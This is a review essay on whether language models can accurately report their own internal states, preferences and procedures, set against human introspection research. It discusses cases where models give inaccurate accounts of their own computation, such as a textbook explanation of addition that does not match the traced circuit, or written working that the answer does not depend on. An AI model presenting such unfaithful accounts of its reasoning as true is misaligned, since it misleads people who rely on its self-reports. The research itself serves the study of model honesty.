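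Swapping in the stored numbers from the haggis question could make the model claim that a food it had freely chosen was prefilled. This worked in all eight subject areas, although in some the swap had to come at the right time. The researchers also tried the reverse in five areas. They prefilled an answer about haggis after the open question, and the model gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that the text was prefilled. Swapping in the numbers from the haggis question reduced this to 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 for the other subjects.

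Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret this as the model comparing the answer with an intention it stored while reading the question. They also tested whether the verdict depends on how surprising the text was to the model. Changing only the part of the stored information that represents surprise had no effect, while changing the rest had the full effect. This rules out surprise as the explanation, but changing the stored information may also have changed which question the model could access, even though the visible text was the same in both runs. An answer about haggis fits a request to describe haggis, so the model would have had no evidence of a prefill, whatever it had intended.

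Lindsey's injection is less open to this objection because it doesn't replace one question with another. A harder test would separate having a thought from intending to say it. Lindsey also found that Claude models represent a word such as "aquariums" more strongly when told to think about it while writing an unrelated sentence, so experimenters could tell a model to think about bread but answer with a different word, then prefill its answer with "bread". A model that only checks whether the word matches its thoughts would accept it, while one that monitors its intentions should say the word was an accident.

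### The case for proprioception

Some of these difficulties come from asking about thoughts and intentions, which are hard to define in a model. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) proposes studying proprioception instead. In people, this is the sense of where their limbs are without looking. It has its own receptors, including stretch receptors in the muscles, and other people can check whether someone's report of their arm's position is correct.

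Geiping agrees with the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker that introspection is not a sense. Introspection has no organ, some philosophers think mental states partly depend on people's awareness of them, and nobody else can check a report against the state. The position of an arm, which proprioception senses, doesn't depend on anyone reporting it. Geiping therefore counts a model's trained ability to report on itself as proprioception if it meets three conditions. The state must exist independently of the report, so that someone with full access to the computation can verify it. The state must not be directly visible in the model's text. Finally, a natural change in the state must change the report even when the text stays the same.

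The main example comes from mixture-of-experts models. Some layers of these models contain many small networks, called experts, and a component called a router chooses a few of them to process each token. A typical question is which expert the router ranked highest at layer 17 for the word "cat". The main model Geiping trained had 32 experts in each of these layers. Training also changes the router's choices, so Geiping took the correct answers from the same run of the model that was used to train it.

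The table shows some results after training. The lookup column gives the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer for each word and question.

| What the model reported | Guessing | Lookup | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked expert | 3.1% | 19.0% | 70.5% |
| Most likely next token other than the one that followed | Below 0.01% | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| How uncertain it was about the next token | 5.6% | 21.8% | 53.8% |
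| Layer at which its prediction stopped changing | 4.2% | 40.2% | 42.1% |
| Leading expert's share of the routing weight | 1.0% | 5.6% | 8.4% |

The trained model clearly learned something about its routing, since it was right 62.5% of the time on questions where the lookup gave the wrong expert. But the lookup is a weak observer because it ignores the rest of the sentence. Another model trained to predict the router's choices from the whole text would be a stronger observer.

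Geiping also compared runs in which the text was the same but the routing differed. Computers round numbers slightly differently when they process a text alone than when they process it alongside others. If two experts are almost tied, rounding can decide which one the router chooses. The trained model usually named one of the two, but when rounding changed the router's choice, the model was effectively guessing which one the router had chosen. Geiping's third condition requires a model to report this kind of natural change.

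The failure suggests that the model estimates which expert the router would choose rather than detecting which one it chose. When Geiping deliberately made larger changes to the routing, models answered better than chance in some conditions, but not when a random expert replaced the top one. Random replacement is the most informative condition because nothing in the text makes that expert a likely choice. However, changing the routing can also disrupt whatever the model uses to answer.

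There is little sign of a general inner sense either. Models trained on all twelve types of question did no better on most of them than models trained on a single group, such as questions about routing. The comparison isn't quite fair to the models trained on all twelve, because their training was spread over more types of question. Geiping's definition doesn't require a dedicated monitoring process, so a model could satisfy it by learning to reconstruct each answer separately.

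The proposal therefore does more to help researchers choose questions with checkable answers than to settle the dispute about inner sense. An experimenter can score a report about expert 12 without first deciding what expert 12 means, whereas "bread" and "pain" may be the wrong names for the states that researchers inject.

### Disabling the parts that understand others

Carruthers disagrees with Nichols and Stich about whether losing the ability to understand other minds also impairs self-knowledge. This is hard to test in people because illness and developmental conditions affect many abilities at once. In a model, researchers could try to disable the components used to understand other minds and measure whether its self-reports get worse.

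Researchers could start with a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. To predict where Sally will look, the model has to distinguish her belief from the truth. A control story could describe a photograph taken before Anne moved the marble and ask where the marble is in it. Model components that matter for answering the question about Sally but not the one about the photograph would be good candidates for a role in understanding minds.

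The researchers would then disable those components and repeat Lindsey's prefill experiment. The "bread" injection should lose much of its effect on the answer if the model interprets itself with the same components, but not if a separate process monitors its state. Disabling other components that matter equally for general tasks would show whether the damage was specific. It would also help to disable the components that let Gemma detect injected concepts and then test its understanding of Sally.

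A search in October 2026 found no study that had tried this. Some related experiments changed how models talk about themselves and then tested their understanding of other minds. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), removing the effects of safety training did not significantly change scores on these tests. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. But whether a model will claim to have a mind is a different question from whether it can report a particular state correctly, and these experiments had no known state to compare with the claims.

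*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) tested models in a game involving a teammate. Models that answered without writing out their reasoning were right about what the teammate knew 95.0% of the time, but right about what they themselves knew only 61.5% of the time. An inner sense of their own knowledge should have made the second kind of question easy. The gap also counts against the idea that models simply apply a good understanding of others to themselves, though they may have that ability and fail to use it when a question contains the word "you".

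Even if the proposed test impaired both abilities, that would not establish that the disabled components do the interpreting. Lindsey speculates that models may have learned to retrieve "thoughts" because it helped them predict what characters in their training text would say about their own minds. The same components might then store a state for Sally or for the assistant, while a separate process reads that state to produce a report. To test this, researchers could restore the stored state while leaving the other components disabled. If correct reports returned, the disabled components had been supplying the state rather than interpreting it.

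## Reports of the weights behind a choice

People who explain a choice often say how much each consideration mattered. Someone who has just rented a flat may say she cared most about noise and hardly at all about price. To check this, researchers offer her many pairs of flats, use regression to estimate how much each attribute influenced her choices, and compare the estimates with her report.

In the usual model, each flat gets a score, which is the sum of its attributes multiplied by their weights. If d is the score of flat A minus the score of flat B, then

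P(she chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

Suppose her weights are −2 for price and −4 for noise, both measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and flat A scores 0.5 higher than B on price and 0.5 lower on noise. Then d = (−2 × 0.5) + (−4 × −0.5) = 1, so she chooses A 73% of the time. The researchers see only her choices, so they estimate her weights by finding the values that make those choices most likely.

### Weights estimated from people's choices

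*Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977) reviewed studies that used regression in this way, a method known as policy capturing, to model the judgements of loan officers, literary critics, trout hatchery employees and US senators. Linear equations accounted for most of the predictable variation in these judgements. But such equations tend to fit well whenever more of an attribute consistently makes an option better and the data are noisy, even if the weights are wrong. A good fit may therefore be weak evidence of how the judge thinks.

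An earlier review had concluded that people's own estimates of their weights were usually poor. John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights*, disputed this with experiments in which they chose the weights themselves. In one, nine students guessed the prices of 100 imaginary diamonds from ratings of their cut, colour, clarity and carat. After each guess, a computer showed the true price, which it calculated as

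price = 200 × cut + 50 × colour + 100 × clarity + 400 × carat + 500

plus a random error. The students then said how important each attribute was. Overall, prices calculated from people's stated weights came close to prices calculated from the true ones, and John and Edwards took this as strong evidence that people are aware of their cognitive processes.

However, the students may have learned how the computer priced diamonds without knowing how they priced them themselves. Three of the nine students reported weights that did not fit their own last 50 guesses. The measure was also lenient, because equal weights on all four attributes would have produced prices that correlated .73 with the true ones.

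*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test. In each of three studies, about 240 people made 100 choices between options with nine attributes, then reported their weights. The average correlation between a person's reported weights and those estimated from their choices was .80 and .86 in the two studies about homes and .57 in the one about films. When the researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, the average guess was .44.

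Morris and colleagues think older studies made people's self-knowledge look worse than it was by assuming that everyone weighs all the attributes. They fitted several methods of choosing to each person's choices and found that only 40% of people used the full weighted sum. About half of those choosing homes considered a single attribute, so naming it was enough to give them a perfect correlation. Without these people, the average correlations were still .75, .82 and .52.

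The participants might have worked out their weights by looking back at their choices. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person in a new group all of one participant's choices and paid them for estimating that participant's weights accurately. These observers' correlations averaged about .63 for homes and .32 for films, well below the participants' own.

This is a stricter control than Nisbett and Wilson's. But people know things about themselves that an observer can't see in 100 choices. Someone who has hated noise since she lived above a bar can report a large weight for noise without having noticed its effect on any choice. Morris and colleagues found that observers who resembled the participant demographically did no better than others, but that doesn't rule out such personal knowledge. Morris and colleagues had also told participants beforehand to pay attention to how they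 chose, so people may know less about their ordinary decisions.

Farber (2026) reports a less favourable result. Of 471 people choosing foods, only 12.9% ranked first the attribute with the largest estimated weight in their choices. But each person made only 27 choices, which is very few for estimating the weights of nine attributes.

*Worth the Weight* reports that language models accurately described the weights behind their choices in a similar test with homes. But models learn from human writing to prefer large, quiet homes and to say that size and quiet matter. A model's report could therefore match its choices through common sense alone, just as the reports of Nisbett and Wilson's readers could for the job applicant's grades.

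### Preferences chosen at random

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave models random preferences so that the models could not use common sense to guess them. They assigned a type of decision to each of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos. For each character, they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options, such as a condo's ceiling height. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 of each character's choices, without including the weights in the training data.

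To find out what the models had learned, the researchers had them make 50 new choices for each character and estimated the weights by regression. These learned weights correlated with the intended ones at .84 and .87. In separate conversations, the researchers showed the models more pairs of options and asked only for the weights, so the models had no earlier choices in front of them to interpret.

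| Correlation of reported weights with learned weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the untrained model | .10 | −.01 |
| After training on choices | .54 | .50 |
| After further training on reports about other characters | .74 | .75 |

A model can't guess random weights from common sense, because Macbeth is as likely to prefer a low ceiling as a high one. A model that always answered that people like high ceilings would be right for about half of the characters. It also can't copy the answers from its training text, because nobody has written about these preferences.

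The training was imperfect, though, so the models may have kept some of their ordinary preferences, which common sense could predict. Plunkett and colleagues therefore compared the untrained models' reports with the learned weights rather than the intended ones. The correlations were close to zero, so common sense explains very little of the trained models' accuracy.

For the last row of the table, the researchers trained the models on correct reports about half of the characters and tested them on the other half. Similar training also improved reports about 100 new characters whose preferences had not been trained into the models, from .46 to .71 in GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 in GPT-4o mini. This result is harder to interpret because the models were using their ordinary ideas about, say, which cereal Jean Valjean would like, so common sense could again make the reports match the weights.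 Asking a different model to guess the same weights would show how much of the accuracy comes from common sense.

Plunkett and colleagues note that the trained models' correlations are similar to the best ones found for people. The comparison is loose, because Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person, whereas the figures for the models combine all the characters. Plunkett and colleagues also do not claim that the models introspected. Training on choices may have given the models a disposition to report the matching weights without introspecting.

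### Accurate choices before accurate reports

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open models to study the computation behind the reports. They trained adapters, small sets of extra parameters added to each layer, and left the original parameters unchanged. They measured decision performance, the correlation between the intended weights and the weights estimated from the model's choices. They also measured what they call faithfulness, the correlation between those estimated weights and the weights the model reported.

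Qwen3 32B learned to act on its preferences long before it could report them accurately. At checkpoint 1,000, an early saved copy of the model, decision performance was already 0.82, but the faithfulness of its reports was only about 0.25. By checkpoint 3,000, decision performance had risen to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83, although the researchers had trained the model only on choices.

Smaller Qwen models eventually chose about as well but did not learn to report the new preferences. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters correlated negatively with their choices, which Atkinson and colleagues can't explain. Only the larger of the two Gemma 4 models gave accurate reports, and its reports improved along with its choices or not at all. The long delay may therefore be specific to Qwen or to how the researchers trained it.

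Qwen3 32B also showed no early dip in faithfulness when it could write out its reasoning before answering. It may have tried out some choices in its reasoning and inferred the weights from them, which would be self-interpretation.

To find where the model stored the preferences, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from one layer after another and measured the effect on choices and reports. The layers that both depended on were five or six places earlier, out of 64, in the later copy than in the early copy. The researchers suggest that the model already has mechanisms for putting information into words, but that these mechanisms can use a preference only if it is stored early enough in the network to reach them.

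They tested this idea on Qwen3 14B, which has 40 layers and gave inaccurate reports when all 40 were trained. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much more accurate, and its choices were still good. Training only later layers never produced accurate reports, so training fewer weights doesn't by itself explain the improvement. This is better evidence than the comparison of the two Qwen3 32B copies, because the researchers controlled where the model could store the preferences and saw the reports change.

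### Comparing the computations behind choices and reports

If choices and reports use the same stored preference, the same parts of an adapter should matter for both. To test this, Atkinson and colleagues trained two small adapters on the same choices for each new character. They added one to the early copy of Qwen3 32B and the other to the later copy. They kept 32 pairs in which both adapters led to good choices but only the later copy's led to accurate reports.

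They then used attribution patching, which estimates how much each part of an adapter contributes to an answer without testing each part separately. This gave two long lists of numbers for each adapter, one for choices (a) and one for reports (b). They compared the lists by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two vectors. Suppose an adapter has three parts that contribute (4, 3, 0) to its choices. If they contribute (3, 4, 0) to its reports, the similarity is (12 + 12 + 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. If they contribute (0, 3, 4), only the middle part contributes to both, and the similarity falls to 9/25 = 0.36. If they contribute (0, 0, 5), no part contributes to both, and the similarity is 0.

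The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful adapters and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, a difference of 0.26 with an interval from 0.16 to 0.36. Layer 38 mattered most for reports in both groups. It also mattered most for choices in the faithful adapters, but in the unfaithful ones layer 49 mattered most for choices. Even in the faithful adapters, an average of 0.34 means that the computations behind choices and reports differed a lot.

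Attribution patching only estimates effects, so the researchers also intervened directly. They switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task, then tested the adapter on the other task. Unfaithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as faithful ones to recover the same share of the full adapter's effect.

However, every faithful adapter was attached to the later copy of the model and every unfaithful one to the early copy. Any other difference between the two copies could have caused the gap in similarity. Comparing characters within a single copy avoids this problem, but the evidence there is much weaker. Across 100 characters in the early copy, the correlation between similarity and faithfulness was only 0.197, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.375. The scores of the faithful and unfaithful adapters also overlap, so the measure can't yet show whether a particular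 model's report is grounded.

### What a shared cause shows

Suppose the model stores Macbeth's dislike of high ceilings in one place and uses it both to choose and to report. Changing what is stored there would change both the choices and the reports, so the reports are grounded in the preference. This would rule out the possibility that the model learned a separate description of Macbeth that happens to match its choices. Atkinson and colleagues call a model with such a separate description a correct confabulator, and suggest that some of their faithful adapters with low similarity may be examples.

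But a shared cause doesn't show that the model observes its decisions. In these experiments, it reported the weights in a conversation where it hadn't made any choices. It could have recalled Macbeth's taste in ceilings, as a person might recall that she has always hated noise. Such a report would miss anything unusual that affected a particular choice. The word pairs in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment had this kind of effect. A student could know which detergents she liked without knowing that "ocean–moon" had made her think of Tide.

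Experimenters could test this by changing one decision without changing the stored preference. They could reduce the effect of ceiling height in the activations just before the model chooses, check that this changes the choice, and then ask the model what weights it used. A model that reports its usual weight for ceiling height is probably reporting the stored preference. A lower weight would suggest that it has information about the decision itself, provided that an unaltered copy reading the same conversation doesn't also report a lower weight.

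Whether these weights are facts about the model is also debatable. They are Macbeth's, and the model may have learned about him much as John and Edwards's students learned about diamonds. Another model trained on the same choices might report his weights equally well, but neither study tested one. The most revealing cases would be those where a model learned a different weight from the intended one, such as −30 for ceilings instead of −60. A model that accurately reported Macbeth's weight would answer −60, while one that accurately reported the weight behind its own choices would answer −30. Plunkett and colleagues think that such differences partly reflect common sense, so experimenters would need to allow for that too.

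The results may not extend to preferences that models acquire in ordinary training, which could be spread more widely through the network than those in a small adapter. The preferences were also unusually simple: each was a weighted sum of five attributes. Such a sum can't express a preference for high ceilings only in small rooms, for example. Most of the people Morris and colleagues tested took shortcuts instead of calculating a full weighted sum. If a model does too, regression will still produce five weights, and the model could report all five correctly while being wrong about how it chooses.

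## Explaining a procedure and carrying it out

Someone can know what mattered in a choice without knowing the steps that led to it. People are often bad at describing steps, even ones they take every day. For example, a cyclist turning right first steers slightly left, and most cyclists don't know they do this.

### Skills that people cannot put into words

Psychologists distinguish procedural knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, from declarative knowledge, the facts and events a person can state. The best-known evidence that the brain separates them comes from H.M., a patient whose surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes in 1953 to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could hardly form new memories of facts or events. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, though he never remembered having tried it before.

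In 1980, Neal Cohen and Larry Squire taught other amnesic patients to read words printed in mirror image. The patients improved about as fast as healthy people but remembered far less about the words and the training. *Preserved motor learning in Alzheimer's disease* (Eslinger and Damasio, 1986) found a similar pattern in patients with Alzheimer's, who couldn't learn a list of common words or a set of unfamiliar faces but improved at a motor skill much as healthy people did.

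These results alone might mean only that skills are easier to learn than facts. But a later experiment also found the opposite pattern. Amnesic patients learned a classification task normally but remembered little of the training, while patients with Parkinson's disease remembered the training but failed to learn the task. *Structure and function of declarative and nondeclarative memory systems* (Squire and Zola, 1996) lists several kinds of learning that don't require conscious memory, including learning to recognise sentences of an artificial grammar.

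The division may not be this strict. *How a Woman With Amnesia Defies Conventional Wisdom About Memory*, from Neuroscience News, describes research on L.S.J., an artist and amateur pilot with severe amnesia. She had forgotten who painted famous pictures and which logo belonged to which company, but she still knew many facts connected with her own skills in art, music, aviation and driving.

In all these cases, researchers inferred separate systems from the abilities that patients had kept or lost. They never saw the procedure that H.M. had learned for moving his hand, so they couldn't have scored a description of it for accuracy. The experiments also tested whether patients remembered their training and the facts they had met in it, not whether they could explain what they were doing. A healthy person who remembers every session with the mirror may still not know how she learned to trace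 the star.

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, tested explanations more directly, in healthy people. One of their tasks was to run a simulated sugar factory by choosing the number of workers each month. The computer calculated the output as

output = 2 × workers − last month's output + a small random error

with workers in hundreds and output in thousands of tonnes. If last month's output was 6, then 7 units of workers produce about 8. The same 7 units produce only about 6 the month after, which makes the rule hard to guess. Practice made people better at running the factory but no better at answering questions about it. Verbal instruction had the opposite effect, unless people also had to talk through their decisions, in which case it improved their control too.

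People who controlled the factory well even tended to answer the questions worse. Critics found that a single memory of past months could produce both results. This is a simpler explanation than two separate stores of knowledge, for which the pattern seems to be strong evidence. Someone who reaches an output of 9 and keeps choosing 9 units of workers will stay at about 9, since 2 × 9 − 9 = 9. She controls the factory well but sees few other situations, so she does badly on questions about them.

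The psychologist John Anderson proposed in the 1980s that instructions turn into skills through practice. A learner driver first recalls each instruction ("press the clutch, then move the lever") and follows it. She gradually builds rules that link a situation directly to an action, so she no longer needs to recall the words. If she later explains how she changes gear, she may be reciting what her instructor told her, even if her movements have since changed.

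### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found what looks like a similar mismatch, but in this case they had traced the model's procedure. Their article on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, completed the prompt "calc: 36+59=".

The researchers gave the model all 10,000 addition problems using two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded which ones activated each feature. The model used two paths to compute the answer.

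- One route estimated the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 activated a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which in turn activated a feature for sums near 92.
- The other route found the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activated a feature for that pair of endings, which in turn activated a feature for sums ending in 5.

Neither route alone determines the sum. But if the estimate limits it to, say, the ten numbers from 88 to 97, and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95. The model doesn't need a separate step for carrying, because the estimate already includes whatever the last digits add to the tens.

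The researchers then asked the model for the sum in one word. After it answered 95, they asked it to explain briefly how it got that answer, and it described the method schools teach.

| Step in the model's explanation | What the researchers found in the trace |
|---|---|
| Added 6 and 9 to get 15 | The endings 6 and 9 led to a last digit of 5 |
| Carried the 1 | No such step |
| Added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9 | A rough estimate of the whole sum |

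The first step is therefore partly right, and the other two are wrong. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes explanations that match a model's outputs from explanations that match its steps. Carrying the one gives the correct answer to every sum, so no test of the model's answers to ordinary sums would have exposed the mistake.

The evidence for the last-digit route is good, because the researchers also found it in settings where nobody asked for a sum. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

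They explain the mismatch by suggesting that the model learned to add and to explain addition by different processes. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, while training shaped the addition circuit without giving the model a description of it. This is plausible, but in that conversation they traced only how the model produced the answer 95, not how it produced the explanation. Eftekharizadeh points out that a model explains itself in a separate computation, which may or may not use whatever produced the answer. The model may also have taken the question as a request to show how the sum should be done, as a pupil would.

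The trace has the usual limits of circuit tracing. It also covers one model, and the explanation covers one sum.

### Later work on arithmetic

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of finding variables inside models, includes a direct test for a carried 1. It uses pairs of sums such as 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, where only the first sum requires a carry. If a model stores the carry separately, copying it from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 92 to 82. The methods had so little success that *MIB* suggests the models tested may contain no such variable. This fits the trace of Claude, although a failed search can't rule out a carry stored in a form that the methods miss.

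The picture of two routes also looks too simple. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B reuses its mechanism for base-10 addition when it works with months, weekdays and times of day. This mechanism consists of several parallel computations that are each ambiguous alone but together identify the answer. A model that said "I used my addition circuit" would be naming a set of computations that researchers group together for convenience.

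Researchers also have an answer key they could use to score a model's own account of how it adds. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes ten components that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Five are attention heads in layers 15 and 16 that move information about the numbers to where the model uses it. But the study used the key only to score explanations by other AI systems that experimented on the circuit, and didn't test Llama's own account.

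### When a model writes out its working

Asking a model to show its working before it answers tests something different from asking it to explain an answer it has already given. If the model writes "carry 1" and then reads the 1 to calculate the tens, the written step is part of the procedure. A person doing long multiplication on paper uses written steps in the same way.

Experiments can test whether a model uses the steps it writes. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) had three models multiply two-digit numbers in written steps. For 23 × 47, a model would write 23 × 7 = 161 and 23 × 40 = 920, then add the products to get 1,081. The researchers raised or lowered one of the written products by up to 9. If 161 becomes 165 and the model then writes 1,085, it is adding the numbers on the page. If it still writes 1,081, it got the answer some other way.

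They used these results to train a probe that classifies calculations without changing the text. They also checked whether the products each model wrote added up to its answer.

| Model | Adds up, and the answer depends on the steps | Adds up, but the answer doesn't depend on them | Doesn't add up, though the answer depends on the steps | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.2% | 7.9% | 26.2% | 53.7% |
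| Qwen3 8B | 58.4% | 23.6% | 7.9% | 10.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54.4% | 15.8% | 6.0% | 23.8% |

The second column matters most. In almost a quarter of its calculations, Qwen wrote consistent working that apparently had no effect on its answer. The test shows only that these answers didn't come from the written products. Hong and colleagues say that the model recalled the answers directly, but it could have calculated them from 23 and 47 by another route. The third column is less worrying than the study's label for it, "unfaithful", suggests. A model that uses the written products but adds them wrongly has made an arithmetic mistake, but it hasn't misdescribed its method.

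Hong and colleagues then trained the models to make their written and internal procedures agree. In multiplication, this mostly changed how the models calculated. Among answers that had moved towards agreement, changing a written product affected the result 29.0% of the time before training and 72.0% afterwards. In tasks about facts and misleading hints, the same kind of training mostly changed what the models wrote, not their internal procedure. So a model's account of its method can become more accurate either because the account improved or because the method changed to fit it. The second case resembles Anderson's learner, whose actions come to follow the instructions. However, the learner then stops using the words, whereas the model depends on them more after training.

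*A model of errors in transformers* gives less direct evidence that written steps can change the procedure. When Gemini Pro added long numbers in its own way, its errors didn't follow a formula that fitted those of two other models. When all three had to list the digits and write down every intermediate result, the formula fitted Gemini Pro too. The paper suggests that, without this requirement, Gemini Pro may switch between methods depending on the length of the numbers. If so, a correct explanation of how it added one pair of numbers might be wrong for a longer pair.

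Training a network on the steps of a procedure doesn't guarantee that it learns them. *Mind The Gap* (2025) trained networks on standard algorithms for searching graphs, including the intermediate steps for some networks. The networks trained on these steps predicted the early ones well but deviated from the algorithm later. The paper also warns that a network can do a task almost perfectly without following the algorithm it was taught.

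### Training models to describe their own computations

If models give the textbook explanation because they have seen many examples of it, training on correct explanations might help. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried this with three kinds of question: what a feature responds to, what would happen if an activation were replaced, and whether an answer would change if a hint were removed from the prompt. They got the correct answers by measuring the feature, replacing the activation or removing the hint.

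The model that gives the explanations is a trained copy of the model it explains, which stays fixed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense. But it means training can't make the explanations correct by changing the computation they describe, the way it did in multiplication.

For the first question, they inserted a feature's vector into the copy as if it were a word and trained the copy to describe it. They also trained other models to describe the same features of Llama 3.1 8B. They used another language model to judge how well each description matched an existing label. Ordinary activations have no labels, so a simulator used the description to predict where the vector would be active. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity, multiplied by 100.

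| Model giving the explanation | New features | Ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the same model) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained conversion | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained conversion | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Llama explained itself far better than Qwen or the much larger Llama explained it, which Li and colleagues take as evidence of privileged access. But two closely related models described new features just as well. When Gemma 2 9B was the model to be explained, a related instruction-tuned model scored 57.1 and Gemma itself scored 43.5. So the advantage doesn't depend on a model explaining itself.

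The same-model copy's advantage seems to depend on representing information in similar directions. The 70B model needs a conversion layer because its vectors have more dimensions. Training that layer beforehand to match the two models' activations almost tripled the 70B model's score on ordinary activations. Similarly, people find notes easier to read in their own language, even if someone else wrote them. The same-model copy also learned from very little data. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 71% of its final score from the language-model judge, while Qwen reached 35% of its own final score, which was lower.

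For the second question, Li and colleagues replaced activations in sentences such as "Paris is the capital of" with activations from a sentence about Rome. The trained explainer had to predict whether the answer would change and what it would be.

| Model being explained | Correct explanations by its own copy | By its own copy without the activation | By the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 64.0% | 59.9% | 54.1% |
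| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 45.2% | 41.7% |

In the middle column, the explainer wasn't given the activation to be inserted, yet its score fell by only three or four points and still beat the other model's. Most of the information it used must therefore have come from the text, the position of the change and what it had learned about how such a model answers. An untrained Qwen was right only 5% of the time, so training did improve the explainer, but mostly not by teaching it to read the inserted state.

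The largest advantage was on the third question. Qwen correctly predicted how removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would affect its own answer 83.4% of the time, while Llama correctly predicted Qwen's answers 58.1% of the time. A copy of Qwen could do this by working out how it would answer without the hint, as in the earlier experiments on self-prediction. Li and colleagues didn't test closely related models on the second or third question, so it isn't clear that being the same model matters there either.

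None of the three questions asks for a sequence of steps. A trained copy of Claude might correctly describe the feature for sums ending in 5 when an experimenter gives it that feature's vector. To explain how it had just added 36 and 59, it would have to find that feature among the other active ones, connect it with the estimate of the sum and report both. An experimenter could train a model on traced explanations of addition and then ask it how it works out a weekday or the year of a citation. If it described those procedures correctly, it would have learned more than a new standard answer about addition.

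### Whether the gap implies two systems

The distinction between procedural and declarative knowledge fits Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition poorly, because the model's explanation has a different origin from a person's. On Anderson's account, people who explain that they carry the one once followed that rule, even if they no longer do. Claude probably learned the explanation from text by people who carry ones, and there is no evidence that its own circuit ever worked that way, so its explanation is more like a person's description of someone else's method.

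*InvestPhilBench* (2026), which tests how models apply the rules of famous investors, uses Anderson's theory to argue that models can't learn reliable procedures from text, because turning facts into skills requires practice. But a model that predicts what follows "36+59=" in its training text is practising addition, and training corrects it each time. The addition circuit is evidence that this kind of practice can produce a skill.

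Other tests find gaps between stating a principle and acting on it, but they measure only behaviour. In *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini stated the right principle in 18.5% to 33.3% of decisions about competing in a market, depending on the prompt, but acted correctly in only 1 of 135. With one prompt, GPT-5-mini scored 25.9% on both stating and acting, which the study describes as closing the gap. Yet its table lists a gap of 14.8%. This could happen if the model sometimes stated the principle but chose wrongly, and equally often did the reverse. Equal scores therefore don't show that the two kinds of knowledge agree, and a gap that changes with the prompt is weak evidence that they are stored separately.

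*ImplicitMemBench* (2026) uses the term "procedural memory" for a model's ability to apply a new rule after 15 misleading turns. If the rule is still in the conversation, the model can look back at it, which H.M. couldn't do with his training. Sometimes a model's explanation is consistent with its performance. In *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025), o3-mini learned an artificial grammar from examples, then said it couldn't find general rules and was comparing new sentences with the ones it had seen. Its judgements fitted this description, since it rejected all the new sentences.

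To show that a model has separate systems for carrying out procedures and explaining them, researchers would need to find one set of components that matters for adding but not for explaining addition, and another that matters for explaining addition but not for adding. They would also need to find the same division across many skills, because almost any two tasks, such as adding numbers and naming capitals, depend on partly different components. For example, disabling one set might stop a model from explaining how it adds, rhymes and translates while it could still do all three, and disabling the other might do the reverse. Researchers haven't shown this in any of the models discussed here.

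An experiment based on the sugar factory could also test whether models store the two kinds of knowledge separately. Researchers could invent an operation that doubles the first number and subtracts the second, so that 7 and 6 give 8. They would train one copy of a model on solved examples and another on sentences that state the rule, then ask both copies to calculate and to explain. If each copy could do only what it had practised, the result would resemble Berry and Broadbent's. They could then train a third copy on both and remove the changes that the examples had made to its weights. Suppose it could still state the rule but no longer calculate, and that removing only the changes made by the sentences left it able to calculate but not to state the rule. The model would then be storing the two kinds of knowledge separately for this operation. If removing either set of changes damaged both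 abilities, the model would be storing at least part of the rule in one place and using it for both.

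## Whether asking for a report changes the state

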